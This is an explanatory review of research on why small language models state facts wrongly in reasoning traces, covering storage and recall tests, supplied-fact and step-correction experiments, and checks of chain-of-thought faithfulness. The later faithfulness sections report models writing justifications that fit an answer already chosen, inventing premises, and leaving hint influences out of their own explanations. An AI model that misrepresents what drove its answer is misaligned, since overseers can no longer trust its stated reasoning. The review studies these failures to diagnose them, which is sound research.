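Calderon and colleagues' figures for the Gemma family suggest that larger models are better at accessing the facts they store. The share of stored facts that a model cannot access even with thinking falls from 91% at 1 billion parameters to 67% at 4 billion, 51% at 12 billion and 41% at 27 billion. The paper concludes that greater size increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve what it can access. Access failures do make up a growing share of all failures, but mainly because storage failures fall so quickly.

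The definitions also make access failures look common. A fact counts as stored after one success but as known only after four, and two of the four questions are reversed. Without thinking, Gemma3-4B answered both direct questions correctly for 54% of its stored facts, but all four questions for about 24%. If a trace uses a fact only in its direct form, the 24% figure understates how many stored facts the model can use.

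### What the storage test can miss

The storage test can miss facts that a model holds, because it uses only one passage and the model may have learned the fact from a differently worded text. The "inference without encoding" profile may include some of these cases, but it never exceeds 1% in the Gemma models, so thinking reveals few such facts. All six tests may miss others.

The threshold matters more. If one correct answer in eight is enough to count a fact as stored, Gemma3-4B's storage failures fall from 57% to 48%. Lucky guesses may explain some of the difference, although the researchers chose facts that are hard to guess from the passage.

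WikiProfile's facts all come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which most models have probably seen in training. A small model may well lack a larger share of the facts in a specialised subject such as pharmacology. WikiProfile's percentages therefore can't replace asking a model separately about each fact that a particular set of problems requires.

### When a trace misstates a known fact

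A model that passes a separate fact question can still get the fact wrong in a trace, sometimes because the trace needs the fact in the other direction. Without thinking, Gemma3-4B correctly answered direct questions about 54% of its stored facts and reversed questions about 37%, while Gemma3-1B managed 35% and 16%. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, at 83% and 74%. When given answer options, Gemma3-4B did slightly better on reversed questions than on direct ones, at 63% against 60%, so it could often pick out an answer that it couldn't produce.

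Wording seems to matter less than direction. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between wordings close to the source and more natural ones, and found no significant difference. This is consistent with the many cases that Yu and colleagues' wording check removed, because two wordings can have the same average score even if the model gets different facts right with each. Asking in several wordings is still worthwhile when diagnosing individual failures.

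Models are also weaker on rare facts. The table compares facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The recall columns give the share of stored facts that a model recalls without thinking.

| Model | Stored, rare | Stored, popular | Recalled, rare | Recalled, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 31.7% | 56.2% | 17.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 65.4% | 88.1% | 32.5% | 56.5% |
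| GPT-5 | 90.7% | 98.4% | 52.9% | 77.8% |

GPT-5 stores most of the rare facts but has trouble recalling them. The paper emphasises this pattern, which holds for all of the 13 models except the three smallest Gemma models. For Gemma3-4B, the storage gap is 24.5 points and the recall gap is 15.1, so rarity affects storage more. When a small model gets a rare fact wrong in a trace, the fact is therefore more likely to be missing from the model than the paper's general conclusion suggests.

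A third reason is that an earlier mistake can lead the model to make others. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models usually began with "yes" or "no" and then gave a justification. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In a new conversation, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as incorrect when asked about them in new conversations, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

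These percentages probably overstate the models' knowledge. The correct reply to a check was usually "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well. Only the senator questions test memory for facts, since the others depend on arithmetic or on flights listed in the prompt. Even so, the results suggest that a model may produce a false statement in a trace because it is consistent with an earlier claim. In the opera question, a model that started with "no" might give Mozart a later birth year to match.

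Asking for steps before the answer reduces the problem. It removed all the errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. When GPT-4 still failed, about 95% of its answers contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately. So when a trace contains several factual errors, it helps to ask about each fact on its own. If the model doesn't know the first fact but knows the later ones, the first error may have caused the others.

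### Written steps can help recall

Writing steps can also help a model recall a fact that it doesn't give when asked directly. *Thinking to Recall* tested this on three models that can answer with or without reasoning, using two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which need only one fact. Over 100 attempts per question, the models found more correct answers with reasoning switched on. In some comparisons for Qwen3-32B, the smallest of the three, the share of questions with at least one correct answer nearly doubled.

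*Thinking to Recall* identifies two ways that reasoning helps Gemini-2.5-Flash recall facts. The first is extra computation. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2% on one set and 55.4% on the other, compared with 20.6% and 45.7% without reasoning. The second is that having related facts in the text helps the model produce the answer. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers gave it the list without the statement that named the tenth king.

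The related facts can themselves be false. On the harder set, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts led to the right answer, against 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Selecting among traces for the same question gives a better comparison. Choosing traces with at least one fact and no false ones raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, but choosing traces with any facts, correct or not, raised it to 30.2%. Avoiding false facts therefore seems to help only a little.

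Asking a fact question without letting the model think can therefore understate what it knows, though the effect may be smaller in small models. With thinking, Gemma3-4B could recall 11% of the stored facts it couldn't recall directly, compared with 40–65% for the large models trained to reason. Thinking can also make answers less reliable. In Yu and colleagues' tests of well-known dates, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the fact questions from 88% to 82%.

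It is best to ask every fact question both with and without thinking. If the model answers correctly only with thinking, it still stores the fact, and a false version in a trace is an access failure. If it answers incorrectly both times, the next check is a storage test like WikiProfile's.

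## Supplying the missing facts and running the model again

If a model doesn't know Mozart's birth year, its wrong answer to the opera question is weak evidence that it can't compare two dates. In a *supplied-fact test*, an investigator adds the year to the prompt and runs the question again. If the model now answers correctly, missing knowledge was the limit, but if it is still wrong, its reasoning is suspect.

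Supplying a missing fact can fix both storage failures and access failures, so the test can't tell them apart. If an error persists, the cause may be bad reasoning, but the list of facts may also be incomplete or the model may have misread it. The model should also be free to write out its steps, because supplied facts barely helped on KnowledgeBerg without written steps.

Supplying the missing facts usually corrects only some of the errors. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked models for lists of three to ten facts, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a choreography award, and then asked again with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. The score of Ministral 3 3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model from Mistral, rose from 3.3 to 37.6 out of 100, while that of Gemma 4 31B rose from 16.0 to 80.5. Missing facts were clearly the larger model's main problem. The smaller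 model had other problems too, though not necessarily with reasoning, because it received up to 400,000 characters of text and may have overlooked the right table.

An average can also hide answers that got worse. A rise from 40% to 50% could mean that the facts repaired 10% of the answers and spoiled none, or that they repaired 30% and spoiled 20%. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) found that adding a passage, even the correct one, spoiled at least 42% of the answers that small models had previously got right. It is best to run each question several times with and without the facts, and to count repaired and spoiled answers separately.

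### Four controls

Even a clear improvement doesn't prove that the model lacked the facts, because the extra text could have helped in other ways. Four controls deal with the most likely ones.

| Control | What the investigator does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Own facts | Supplies facts the model itself stated in an earlier attempt | A gain from the list format, or from rereading facts it had already recalled |
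| Irrelevant facts | Supplies true facts from another problem | A gain from any extra text |
| Shuffled order | Supplies the same facts in several random orders | A gain from an order that lays out the solution |
| Leak check | Tests whether the facts give away the answer without any reasoning | A gain from copying |

Leaks are the hardest to rule out. "Mozart was born 14 years before Beethoven" is true, but it also answers the opera question. *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (2026) gives an idea of how much a leak can matter. Three small models had to work out how two people in a story are related. With all the true family facts in the prompt, none got more than 21% right. When the prompt also included the relation itself, Llama 3.2 3B reached about 62%. If the supplied facts include such statements, a model that can't make the inference will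 look like one that lacked knowledge.

Searching the facts for the answer catches only the most obvious leaks. The investigator can also have the model answer immediately, without written steps, and see whether the facts still help. For multiple-choice questions, another check is to show the model the facts and options without the question. If it does better than chance, the facts are pointing to the answer.

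### KRUX

The most detailed supplied-fact test on small models is KRUX, which Li and colleagues ran mainly on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It has three steps:

1. A source model answers the question, and the researchers keep its trace.
2. DeepSeek-R1 extracts every fact, definition and mechanism from the trace. It rewrites each as a sentence that makes sense on its own and leaves out the details of the particular question.
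3. The tested model receives these sentences before the question. The researchers repeat this five times, with the sentences in a different random order each time.

One extracted fact is "Morpholinos are antisense oligonucleotides that bind to complementary RNA sequences." The facts can come from DeepSeek-R1 or from the tested model itself, which provides the own-facts control. Li and colleagues also trained versions of the two small models on DeepSeek-R1's traces from mathematics, science or both, to compare the effect of better reasoning with that of supplied facts.

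The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Set-up | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| With the model's own facts | 34.2% | 29.1% |
| With DeepSeek-R1's facts | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| Trained on mathematics traces | 39.5% | 36.2% |
| Trained on science traces | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| Trained on both | 40.8% | 39.4% |
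| Trained on mathematics traces, with DeepSeek-R1's facts | 53.5% | 53.8% |

Adding facts from DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy by 12 points for Qwen and 15 for Llama, while adding the models' own facts made almost no difference. The order of the facts hardly mattered, since the standard deviation across the shuffled runs was at most 1.5 points. Guessing alone gives 25% accuracy, so the share of questions the models can solve rose by more than accuracy did. If the models guess evenly whenever they can't solve a question, that share rose from about 4% to 25% for Llama.

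The untrained models with DeepSeek-R1's facts also beat all the trained versions without them. (The paper prints identical scores for the trained models alone and with their own facts, so one set is probably mislabelled. Own facts had so little effect on the untrained models that this is unlikely to change the comparison.)

Li and colleagues conclude that retrieving relevant knowledge is a key bottleneck. The last row of the table suggests that reasoning is one too. With the same facts in the prompt, the versions trained on mathematics scored 6 points higher than the untrained Qwen and 10 points higher than the untrained Llama, although their training contained no science. They still failed more than 46% of the questions.

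### Better recall without more knowledge

Mathematics training improved the models' science scores even when they were not given the missing facts. The training may have taught them some science or made them better at recalling facts they had already stored. Li and colleagues tested both explanations.

They first extracted the facts that the mathematics-trained models had used in their traces and turned each into a multiple-choice question with four to six wrong options. On the GPQA facts, Qwen answered 72.3% correctly before the mathematics training and 73.0% after it. Llama answered 70.9% correctly before and 68.9% after. So the training had not noticeably increased what the models knew.

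The researchers then gave the untrained models the facts from the trained models' traces. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, this raised Qwen's score from 59.0% with its own facts to 63.7%, and Llama's from 47.7% to 53.9%. On GPQA, Qwen gained only 2.7 points. The trained models had learned no more of the facts than the untrained ones, but their traces included more useful facts.

This fits with evidence that written steps help a model recall facts it already stores. It also shows that recall and reasoning overlap, because a model has to work out which facts the question needs in order to write down useful ones. Leaving out a needed fact counts as a recall error, but training in reasoning can evidently make such errors less common.

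### Facts that narrow the search

Supplying the four facts for the opera question also shows the model which facts matter. It no longer has to select among birth years, premieres and the composers' ages. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a smaller search, even if the model could already recall every fact. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results an upper bound on the benefit of recall.

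Their own example shows how much the supplied facts can narrow the choice of answers. The question describes a gene therapy that makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene, and asks which of four structures is not involved: a lariat, antisense, R-loops or a polyA tail. DeepSeek-R1's facts include that R-loops are "not directly involved" in the relevant kind of splicing and that adding a polyA tail is "unrelated" to skipping. Together, these two facts narrow the choice from four options to two, although neither identifies an option as the correct answer. A model that simply matched words would then have a 50% chance of being right.

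The researchers checked the facts from 100 traces by hand and found no leaks. They also argue that a leak would have changed a model's score when it received its own facts. But a leak from Qwen's own trace would repeat an answer Qwen already gives, so it wouldn't change the score. The test also can't detect leaks from DeepSeek-R1's trace, which matter more because DeepSeek-R1's answers are right more often. The same problem affects the mathematics-trained models, whose facts come from traces with more correct answers.

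The size of the gain also depends on which model extracts the facts. When Qwen3-30B replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the extractor, working from the same traces, the advantage over own facts fell from 13.0 to 8.5 points for Qwen and from 14.5 to 10.5 for Llama. The benefit is still clear, but no single figure gives the exact share of failures due to missing knowledge.

Mixing the needed facts with true but unneeded facts on the same topic would make the test stricter, because the model would still have to select the relevant ones. Asking the model for each fact separately beforehand would also make it stricter. If supplying only the facts it gave correctly still repairs the answer, the model had stored those facts but failed to retrieve them or to identify them as relevant.

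### Testing a point inside the trace

KRUX supplies facts before the model starts. An investigator can also supply them partway through a wrong trace, which shows whether the model could still have recovered from there. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, did this on a large scale. (This is a different group from the one behind ReasoningFlow.)

Their main measure is the *continuation value*, V(*s*). To calculate it, they cut a trace at a point *s*, let the model continue from there *N* times, and count the correct answers:

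V(*s*) = (continuations that reach the correct answer) / *N*.

If six of eight continuations are correct, V(*s*) is 0.75. The researchers used eight continuations and divided the points into two groups:

- At an *execution bottleneck*, at least one continuation succeeds, so V(*s*) > 0. The model can reach the answer from there but doesn't do so reliably.
- At a *knowledge bottleneck*, no continuation succeeds, so V(*s*) = 0. The model can't find, reconstruct or use the information it needs by thinking further.

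They tested Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and three Gemma 4 models (E2B, E4B and 12B). The questions were 93 competition mathematics problems and the hardest part of GPQA without its answer options. They kept the problems that a model solved in 25–75% of 16 attempts. Then they cut incorrect traces at 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% of their length and compared what happened after three kinds of insertion:

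- a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, is that correct?";
- a hint with relevant information, written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model that had first solved the problem;
- a hint written for an unrelated problem.

These are *paired interventions*, because each comparison starts from the same point and differs only in the inserted text. The effect of an insertion *q* is

ΔV = V(*s* with *q*) − V(*s*).

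At knowledge bottlenecks, the relevant hint raised V(*s*) much more than the prompt to reconsider did, and the unrelated hint had little effect. The unrelated hint is an essential control because V(*s*) starts at zero at these points and can only stay the same or rise, so some increase would appear by chance whatever the researchers inserted.

Reconsidering helped mainly at execution bottlenecks. The researchers also looked at places where a model wrote "wait" or "hmm" unprompted, and compared its continuations with ones where they had banned such words. Small models often expressed doubt, but doing so improved their answers less than it did for larger models.

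The small models also benefited less from relevant hints. On problems that both had failed, the largest model in each family gained more than the next smaller one. Its overall gain seemed smaller only because its remaining failures were on different problems. A supplied-fact test can therefore underestimate how much knowledge a small model lacks, because the model may need a fact and still be unable to use it when it is supplied.

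Knowledge bottlenecks were much more common in science than in mathematics, as one would expect if science depends more on specific facts. But the science hints mostly supplied missing facts, while the mathematics hints described the main strategy or the direction of the derivation. A model that recovers after reading a strategy has received help with its reasoning, so the mathematics results show that outside help works where reconsidering doesn't, but not that the model lacked a fact.

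### What zero successes can mean

The distinction between the two bottlenecks depends on eight samples, which is too few to show that the model cannot produce a correct answer. If the true success rate is 10%, the chance of eight failures in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The table gives the chance of no successes at other rates and sample sizes.

| True success rate | 8 continuations | 16 continuations | 64 continuations |
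|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | Almost 0% |

Lee and colleagues checked this with Qwen3-4B. Of 76 points with no success in eight continuations, 28 had at least one success by the 64th, so more than a third of the "knowledge bottlenecks" changed category simply because the researchers drew more samples. Relevant hints still helped far more than prompts to reconsider at these 28 points.

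A knowledge error can also be misclassified as an execution error. In one of the paper's examples, a model calculating the torque on an antenna uses the wrong area for the drag on a cylinder. Two of eight continuations succeeded, which makes this an execution bottleneck. But when the model was given the formula for the area of a cylinder facing the flow, all eight succeeded.

A more basic problem is that V(*s*) = 0 doesn't show why the model fails. Suppose a trace has both birth years right and then states that Mozart was born later. The model may build on that statement and answer no in every continuation, although no fact is missing. The problems in this study make such cases likely. If a model solves a problem in at least a quarter of its attempts without answer options to guess from, it probably has the necessary facts. A point with V(*s*) = 0 in one of its failed traces may then mark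 an error that the model doesn't correct.

The token limit also matters. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) tested Ministral 3 3B and Gemma 4 E4B on 89 mathematics problems, using fresh attempts of different lengths. Among the problems each model did not solve almost at once, the share Ministral could solve rose from 0% with 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192, while Gemma's share stayed at 10–12%. At the lower limit, both models would appear to be stuck, but Ministral only needed more tokens. This is less of a concern in Lee and colleagues' study, which allowed about 32,000 tokens per continuation.

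The table lists checks for each explanation.

| Why no continuation succeeds | Check |
|---|---|
| Success is rare but possible | Sample 64 continuations |
| The model runs out of tokens | Raise the limit and count unfinished answers |
| An earlier false step misleads every continuation | Cut the trace before that step, or start again |
| A fact is missing | Supply only that fact |
| The model can't find a plan or carry it out | Supply the facts, then a plan |

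The training method in *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical way to do the last two checks. It gives a model graded hints on mathematics problems that the model never solves unaided. The first hint names the concept or formula the model needs, the next outlines a plan, and the last gives a concrete calculation. The hints stop as soon as the model succeeds. For the opera question, the hints could be the birth years, then "compare the two years", then "1756 is earlier than 1770".

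If the model succeeds when given only the facts, missing knowledge was probably the limit. If it also needs the plan, it had trouble deciding what to do, and if it needs the calculation, it had trouble carrying out the plan. Each kind of hint also gives the model another chance to succeed by luck, so a fair comparison needs the same number of attempts without a hint. A hint that names a formula can also give away part of the plan. More help doesn't always work better. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), which supplied increasing numbers of reasoning steps, success with one number of steps guaranteed success with the next on only 25–32% of problems. The extra steps sometimes distracted the model.

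### FlyBy: letting the model ask

If some failures come from missing information, a model that can request it should do better than one that only reasons for longer. Lee and colleagues built such a system, FlyBy, by training Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to send short questions to larger models while reasoning. The larger model receives the question but not the original problem, and is told to reply with concepts, formulas or facts and not to solve anything. The system rejects questions that copy too much of the problem.

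One medical problem concerns a patient with a mechanical heart valve. FlyBy-4B generated a question about what causes anaemia in such patients, and the reply named a leak around the valve as a common cause. The reply didn't mention the correct answer, an ultrasound scan through the oesophagus, but the model reached it using this fact. None of eight continuations gave the correct answer before the question, and seven did afterwards.

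The researchers compared the systems on 1,158 problems from six benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge. Qwen3-4B had solved each problem in at most 4 of 16 attempts.

| Model | Solved at least once in eight attempts | Average accuracy of one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra reasoning training | 21.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, able to ask but not trained to | 24.4% | 6.9% |
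| Qwen3-4B, one question before it starts | 34.1% | 14.0% |
| FlyBy-4B | 46.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.2% | 15.3% |
| FlyBy-8B | 51.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6% | 22.0% |

FlyBy-4B solved more problems within eight attempts than Qwen3-14B, which cost 2.7 times as much to run, but Qwen3-14B was more accurate on a single attempt. The problems were selected to be hard for Qwen3-4B, which makes every other model look better by comparison.

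The two rows for training and access are the most useful for diagnosis. Neither extra reasoning training alone nor the ability to ask without training in how to use it changed the results much. The model had to learn what to ask and how to use the reply, which agrees with the finding that small models make poor use of the information they receive. In a separate test on 50 problems, at the points where FlyBy-4B chose to ask, asking raised V(*s*) by an average of 5.3 percentage points, while thinking further gave almost no improvement.

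To check for leaks, the researchers gave 692 of the replies to Qwen3-4B along with the problem and made it answer without thinking. Accuracy rose only from 10.2% to 12.2%, so the replies rarely gave away the answer outright. They could still have helped in subtler ways, since a reply that names the right approach may help much more when the model can write out its steps. FlyBy is good evidence that outside information can correct many small-model failures, but it doesn't show how much of that information consisted of facts.

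### Correcting one step

A more targeted test is to correct a single step in the trace and let the model continue from there. In the earlier test for load-bearing errors, a labeller corrected the step and worked through the rest of the argument. Here the model finishes the argument, so the test also shows whether it can use the correction.

Suppose the question is how many years older Mozart was than Beethoven. The answer is 14, which is hard to guess. A trace gives Mozart's birth year as 1776 and reaches a wrong answer. The table shows invented results for three versions of the trace.

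| Text the model continues from | V(*s*) |
|---|---|
| The trace up to and including the false year, 1776 | 0.05 |
| The trace cut just before the year | 0.60 |
| The trace with the year corrected to 1756 | 0.95 |

The false year lowers the value by 0.55, the difference between the first two values. Supplying the right year raises it by 0.35, the difference between the last two. The model usually recalls the year when it gets another chance, so the fact is stored and the error is an access failure. If the middle value were also 0.05, the model would rarely recall the year at this point, and the next test would be a separate fact question. If V(*s*) stayed low even with 1756 supplied, the investigator would need to look for a second error in a later step.

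In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried single-step correction on 334 competition mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The model compared its own failed trace with a reference solution, found the first wrong step and wrote a replacement. The researchers discarded replacements that contained the final answer, then sampled 32 continuations for each problem.

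| Text the model continued from | Problems solved at least once | Correct continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 40 | 0.10% |
| Trace cut just before the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| Trace including the wrong step | 29 | 0.07% |
| Trace with the step corrected | 80 | 1.56% |

Correcting one step made success about 22 times as likely and made far more problems solvable. Cutting the trace before the error hardly helped, so the model tended to go wrong again without the correction. It did no better from that point than when it started from scratch, which is why the controls should include a fresh start.

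But 254 of the 334 problems remained unsolved, and more than 98% of the continuations from a corrected step still failed. The first wrong step was evidently not the only obstacle on most of these problems. With such a low success rate, a small test could easily miss a real effect. If every continuation had a 1.56% chance of success, a test of eight continuations would produce no successes 88% of the time.

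A correction may also fail because it is badly written. When a larger Qwen model with 30 billion parameters wrote the replacements, the number of solved problems rose from 80 to 101. When the 4-billion-parameter model wrote them without the reference solution, the number fell to 47. For a diagnosis, a person should check each replacement and keep it as narrow as possible. Changing 1776 to 1756 supplies only a fact, but adding "so we should subtract the two years" also supplies a plan.

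The method works best on early steps. Correcting the last inference in a trace usually means writing the answer, which the model then only has to copy. A better way to test that inference is to leave it out, make sure all the facts above it are correct, and see how often the model draws the right conclusion.

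## Checking that the written steps produced the answer

Diagnosing an error by reading a trace assumes that the trace is *faithful*, meaning that its written steps determined the answer. But a model that is already likely to answer "no" to the opera question might give Mozart's birth year as 1776 to fit that answer. A labeller would record a recall error, even though correcting the year might change only the justification and not the answer. Unlike the unused errors in ReasoningFlow, which never connect to an answer, this one looks as if it caused the answer.

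### Errors that fit an answer already chosen

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, deliberately produced errors of this kind in five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They first trained a simple classifier to predict each final answer from the model's internal activity just before the trace began. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored at least 0.988 for questions about anachronisms but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where writing out the steps helped most.

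They then pushed the model's internal activity towards the opposite answer while it was writing. This often changed the answer. Many of the new traces contained either an invented premise, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", or true premises with a conclusion that didn't follow. A labeller would call the first a recall error and the second a reasoning error, although the same intervention caused both.

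The experiment shows that small models can write such traces, but not how often they do so without interference. The push also continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have changed some answers directly. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in reasoning models deciding whether to use an outside tool. When the researchers flipped the decision, the trace often justified the new one.

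A prompt can have the same effect. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) asked a model to write a student's faulty solution ending in a given wrong answer. In one case, the model correctly reached 18, then changed the calculation without justification to get the required 36. The last step looks like a reasoning error, but the model had just solved the problem.

### Early tests and the effect of size

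In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that the added text shifted the models' answers considerably, but that their written steps never mentioned it.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested traces without such misleading prompts in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut a 175-billion-parameter model's traces short, or changed one sentence and let the model continue. In one example, they changed 24% of a group to 20%. The model used the false figure and reached 6%, which was not one of the answer options, then chose 4.67%.

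Writing a trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The model got 82–96% of the science questions right without writing one, compared with 28% of the algebra problems.

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes changed their answer when they wrote a trace. On seven of eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six of the tasks, it also changed its answer more often than the models smaller than itself, which gained little or no accuracy from writing steps. People sometimes cite the first result as evidence that smaller models' traces are more faithful, but the second result counts against this.

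The measure can also be misleading for weak models. A weak model that favours option A will often choose A both with and without a trace, so its answer appears not to depend on the steps. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the comparison with other model families and corrected for such preferences. After the correction, small models looked much less unfaithful, and the corrected measure closely followed accuracy.

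*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) avoids this problem with a puzzle in which every step has a known right answer. A model tracks four letters through 2 to 24 swaps and writes the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a different, equally possible one and let the model continue. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Followed the altered step | Returned to the true arrangement | Other wrong or unreadable result |
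|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18% | 3% | 79% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 1% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7% | 3% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29% | 2% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 2% | 25% |

Xin concludes that larger models rely more on their steps, even on problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the point of the edit. But the model still has to track the remaining swaps, and a weak model often gets those wrong, so the last column probably reflects models losing track of the swaps more than ignoring the text. No model's answer contradicted its own last step in more than 2% of cases, which suggests that even the smallest models took their answers from what they had written.

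Xin's result is compatible with Lanham and colleagues' because the puzzle is hard to solve without writing. When models had to answer immediately, every capable model scored at chance, about 4%, with four or more swaps, while Qwen3-8B got 45% right with two. Most questions used to study recall are closer to the two-swap case, since they need only a few facts and one short inference. A model can often answer them without the trace, so their traces need a faithfulness check more than those of long calculations do.

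### Three checks on one trace

Many different birth years give the same answer to the yes-or-no opera question, so a faithfulness check should instead ask how many years older Mozart was than Beethoven (14). Suppose a trace gives Mozart's birth year as 1760 and Beethoven's as 1770, and answers 10.

The most useful check is to alter a fact in the model's written steps. The investigator changes 1760 to 1751, deletes all the text after that year and lets the model continue. The year 1751 works well because it leads to 19, which is neither the true answer nor the model's original one.

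| New answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 19 | The model used the written year |
| 10 | The answer was already fixed, or the model went back to 1760 |
| 14 | The model recalled the true year, 1756 |
| Anything else | The model miscalculated, or the edit disrupted it |

The model's continuation helps explain the result. If it writes "Wait, Mozart was born in 1760" and answers 10, it has probably stored the false year, and the error still counts as a recall error. If it leaves 1751 in place and still answers 10, the written year did not determine the answer.

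A second check is to cut the trace short after each step and ask for the answer right away. If the model answers 10 only when both birth years are in the text, it probably needs them. If it answers 10 after the first step, which only names Mozart as the composer of *The Magic Flute*, it didn't need the later steps.

The third is to *ask for the answer without a trace*. If the model still usually answers 10, the trace may be a later justification. But the model may also have recalled 1760 and subtracted it from 1770 without writing the steps down, so the diagnosis of a recall error would still be right. Asking for Mozart's birth year in a new conversation helps decide between the two.

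These checks can give conflicting results because a model may follow its trace even when it doesn't need it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted a misleading trace, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. Cutting or removing the trace therefore can't show that the model ignored it.

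Each check needs repeated samples, along with continuations from the unedited trace, to show how often the answer changes by chance. Asking the model what influenced its answer is a poor substitute for these checks. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into traces and then asked the models why their answers had changed. The models' explanations omitted the most extreme hints more than 90% of the time.

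### Following a planted error or recovering from it

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested how planted errors affect 13 models on school mathematics problems. Each model received the beginning of a correct solution or the same text with one false calculation, such as 42 + 14 = 54, and had to finish it. There were 100 problems for each type of change.

| Model | Correct beginning | With the arithmetic error | Drop in points |
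|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | 58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% | 35 |
| Ministral 8B | 98% | 69% | 29 |

The paper's headline figure, a loss of 50–60% for small models, applies only to the two smallest. The two 8-billion-parameter models lost about half as much, and the eight largest models lost at most 8 points. Other changes did less damage. Removing steps lowered Ministral 3B's score by 15 points, and adding irrelevant ones lowered it by 6.

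The drop in accuracy doesn't show how many models followed the planted error, because a model could also fail for another reason. In one example, GPT-4o-mini followed it, halving 54 and answering 27 instead of 28. The models hadn't written the solution that contained the error, so the test partly measures whether a model checks text in its prompt.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the models' own traces instead. They tested nine reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic problems. At five points in each trace, they made one of seven changes, including a false mathematical fact, a wrong step and an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. They then sampled eight continuations.

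In most of the eight, the models still usually reached the right answer, although the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worst. Recovery depended more on the model that continued the trace than on the one that started it. When QwQ-32B continued traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it recovered on 97% of the problems. When the smaller model continued QwQ-32B's traces, it recovered on 67%, about the same as with its own.

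Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." One of the most damaging changes was a paraphrase that kept the meaning but removed much of the doubt. An investigator who alters a birth year should therefore keep the rest of the wording unchanged.

These results probably overstate how well the models recover in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only problems that all nine had already solved. A model may not know enough to notice a planted error on a question it usually gets wrong.

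Larger models follow altered steps more often in Xin's puzzle but recover from them more often in the other two studies. Xin's explanation is that a false sum conflicts with numbers still in the problem, so a capable model can recalculate it. An altered arrangement of letters looks possible, and the model would have to redo every earlier swap to notice the change.

If planting an error in a written step changes the answer as the error implies, the answer depends on that step. If the model openly corrects the error, it is also using the written steps. Only an unchanged answer with no written correction suggests that the step didn't matter, and even then the model may have recalculated without writing it down.

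### Correct steps and a wrong answer

Conversely, a model can write correct steps and then not use their result. In each of its 31 errors on the Novel Operator Test, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly reached "true" in its last step and then answered "false". The test, from Rao and colleagues, consists of true/false puzzles in which some operations have invented names, such as BLIF, which gives "true" only when the first input is true and the second is false.

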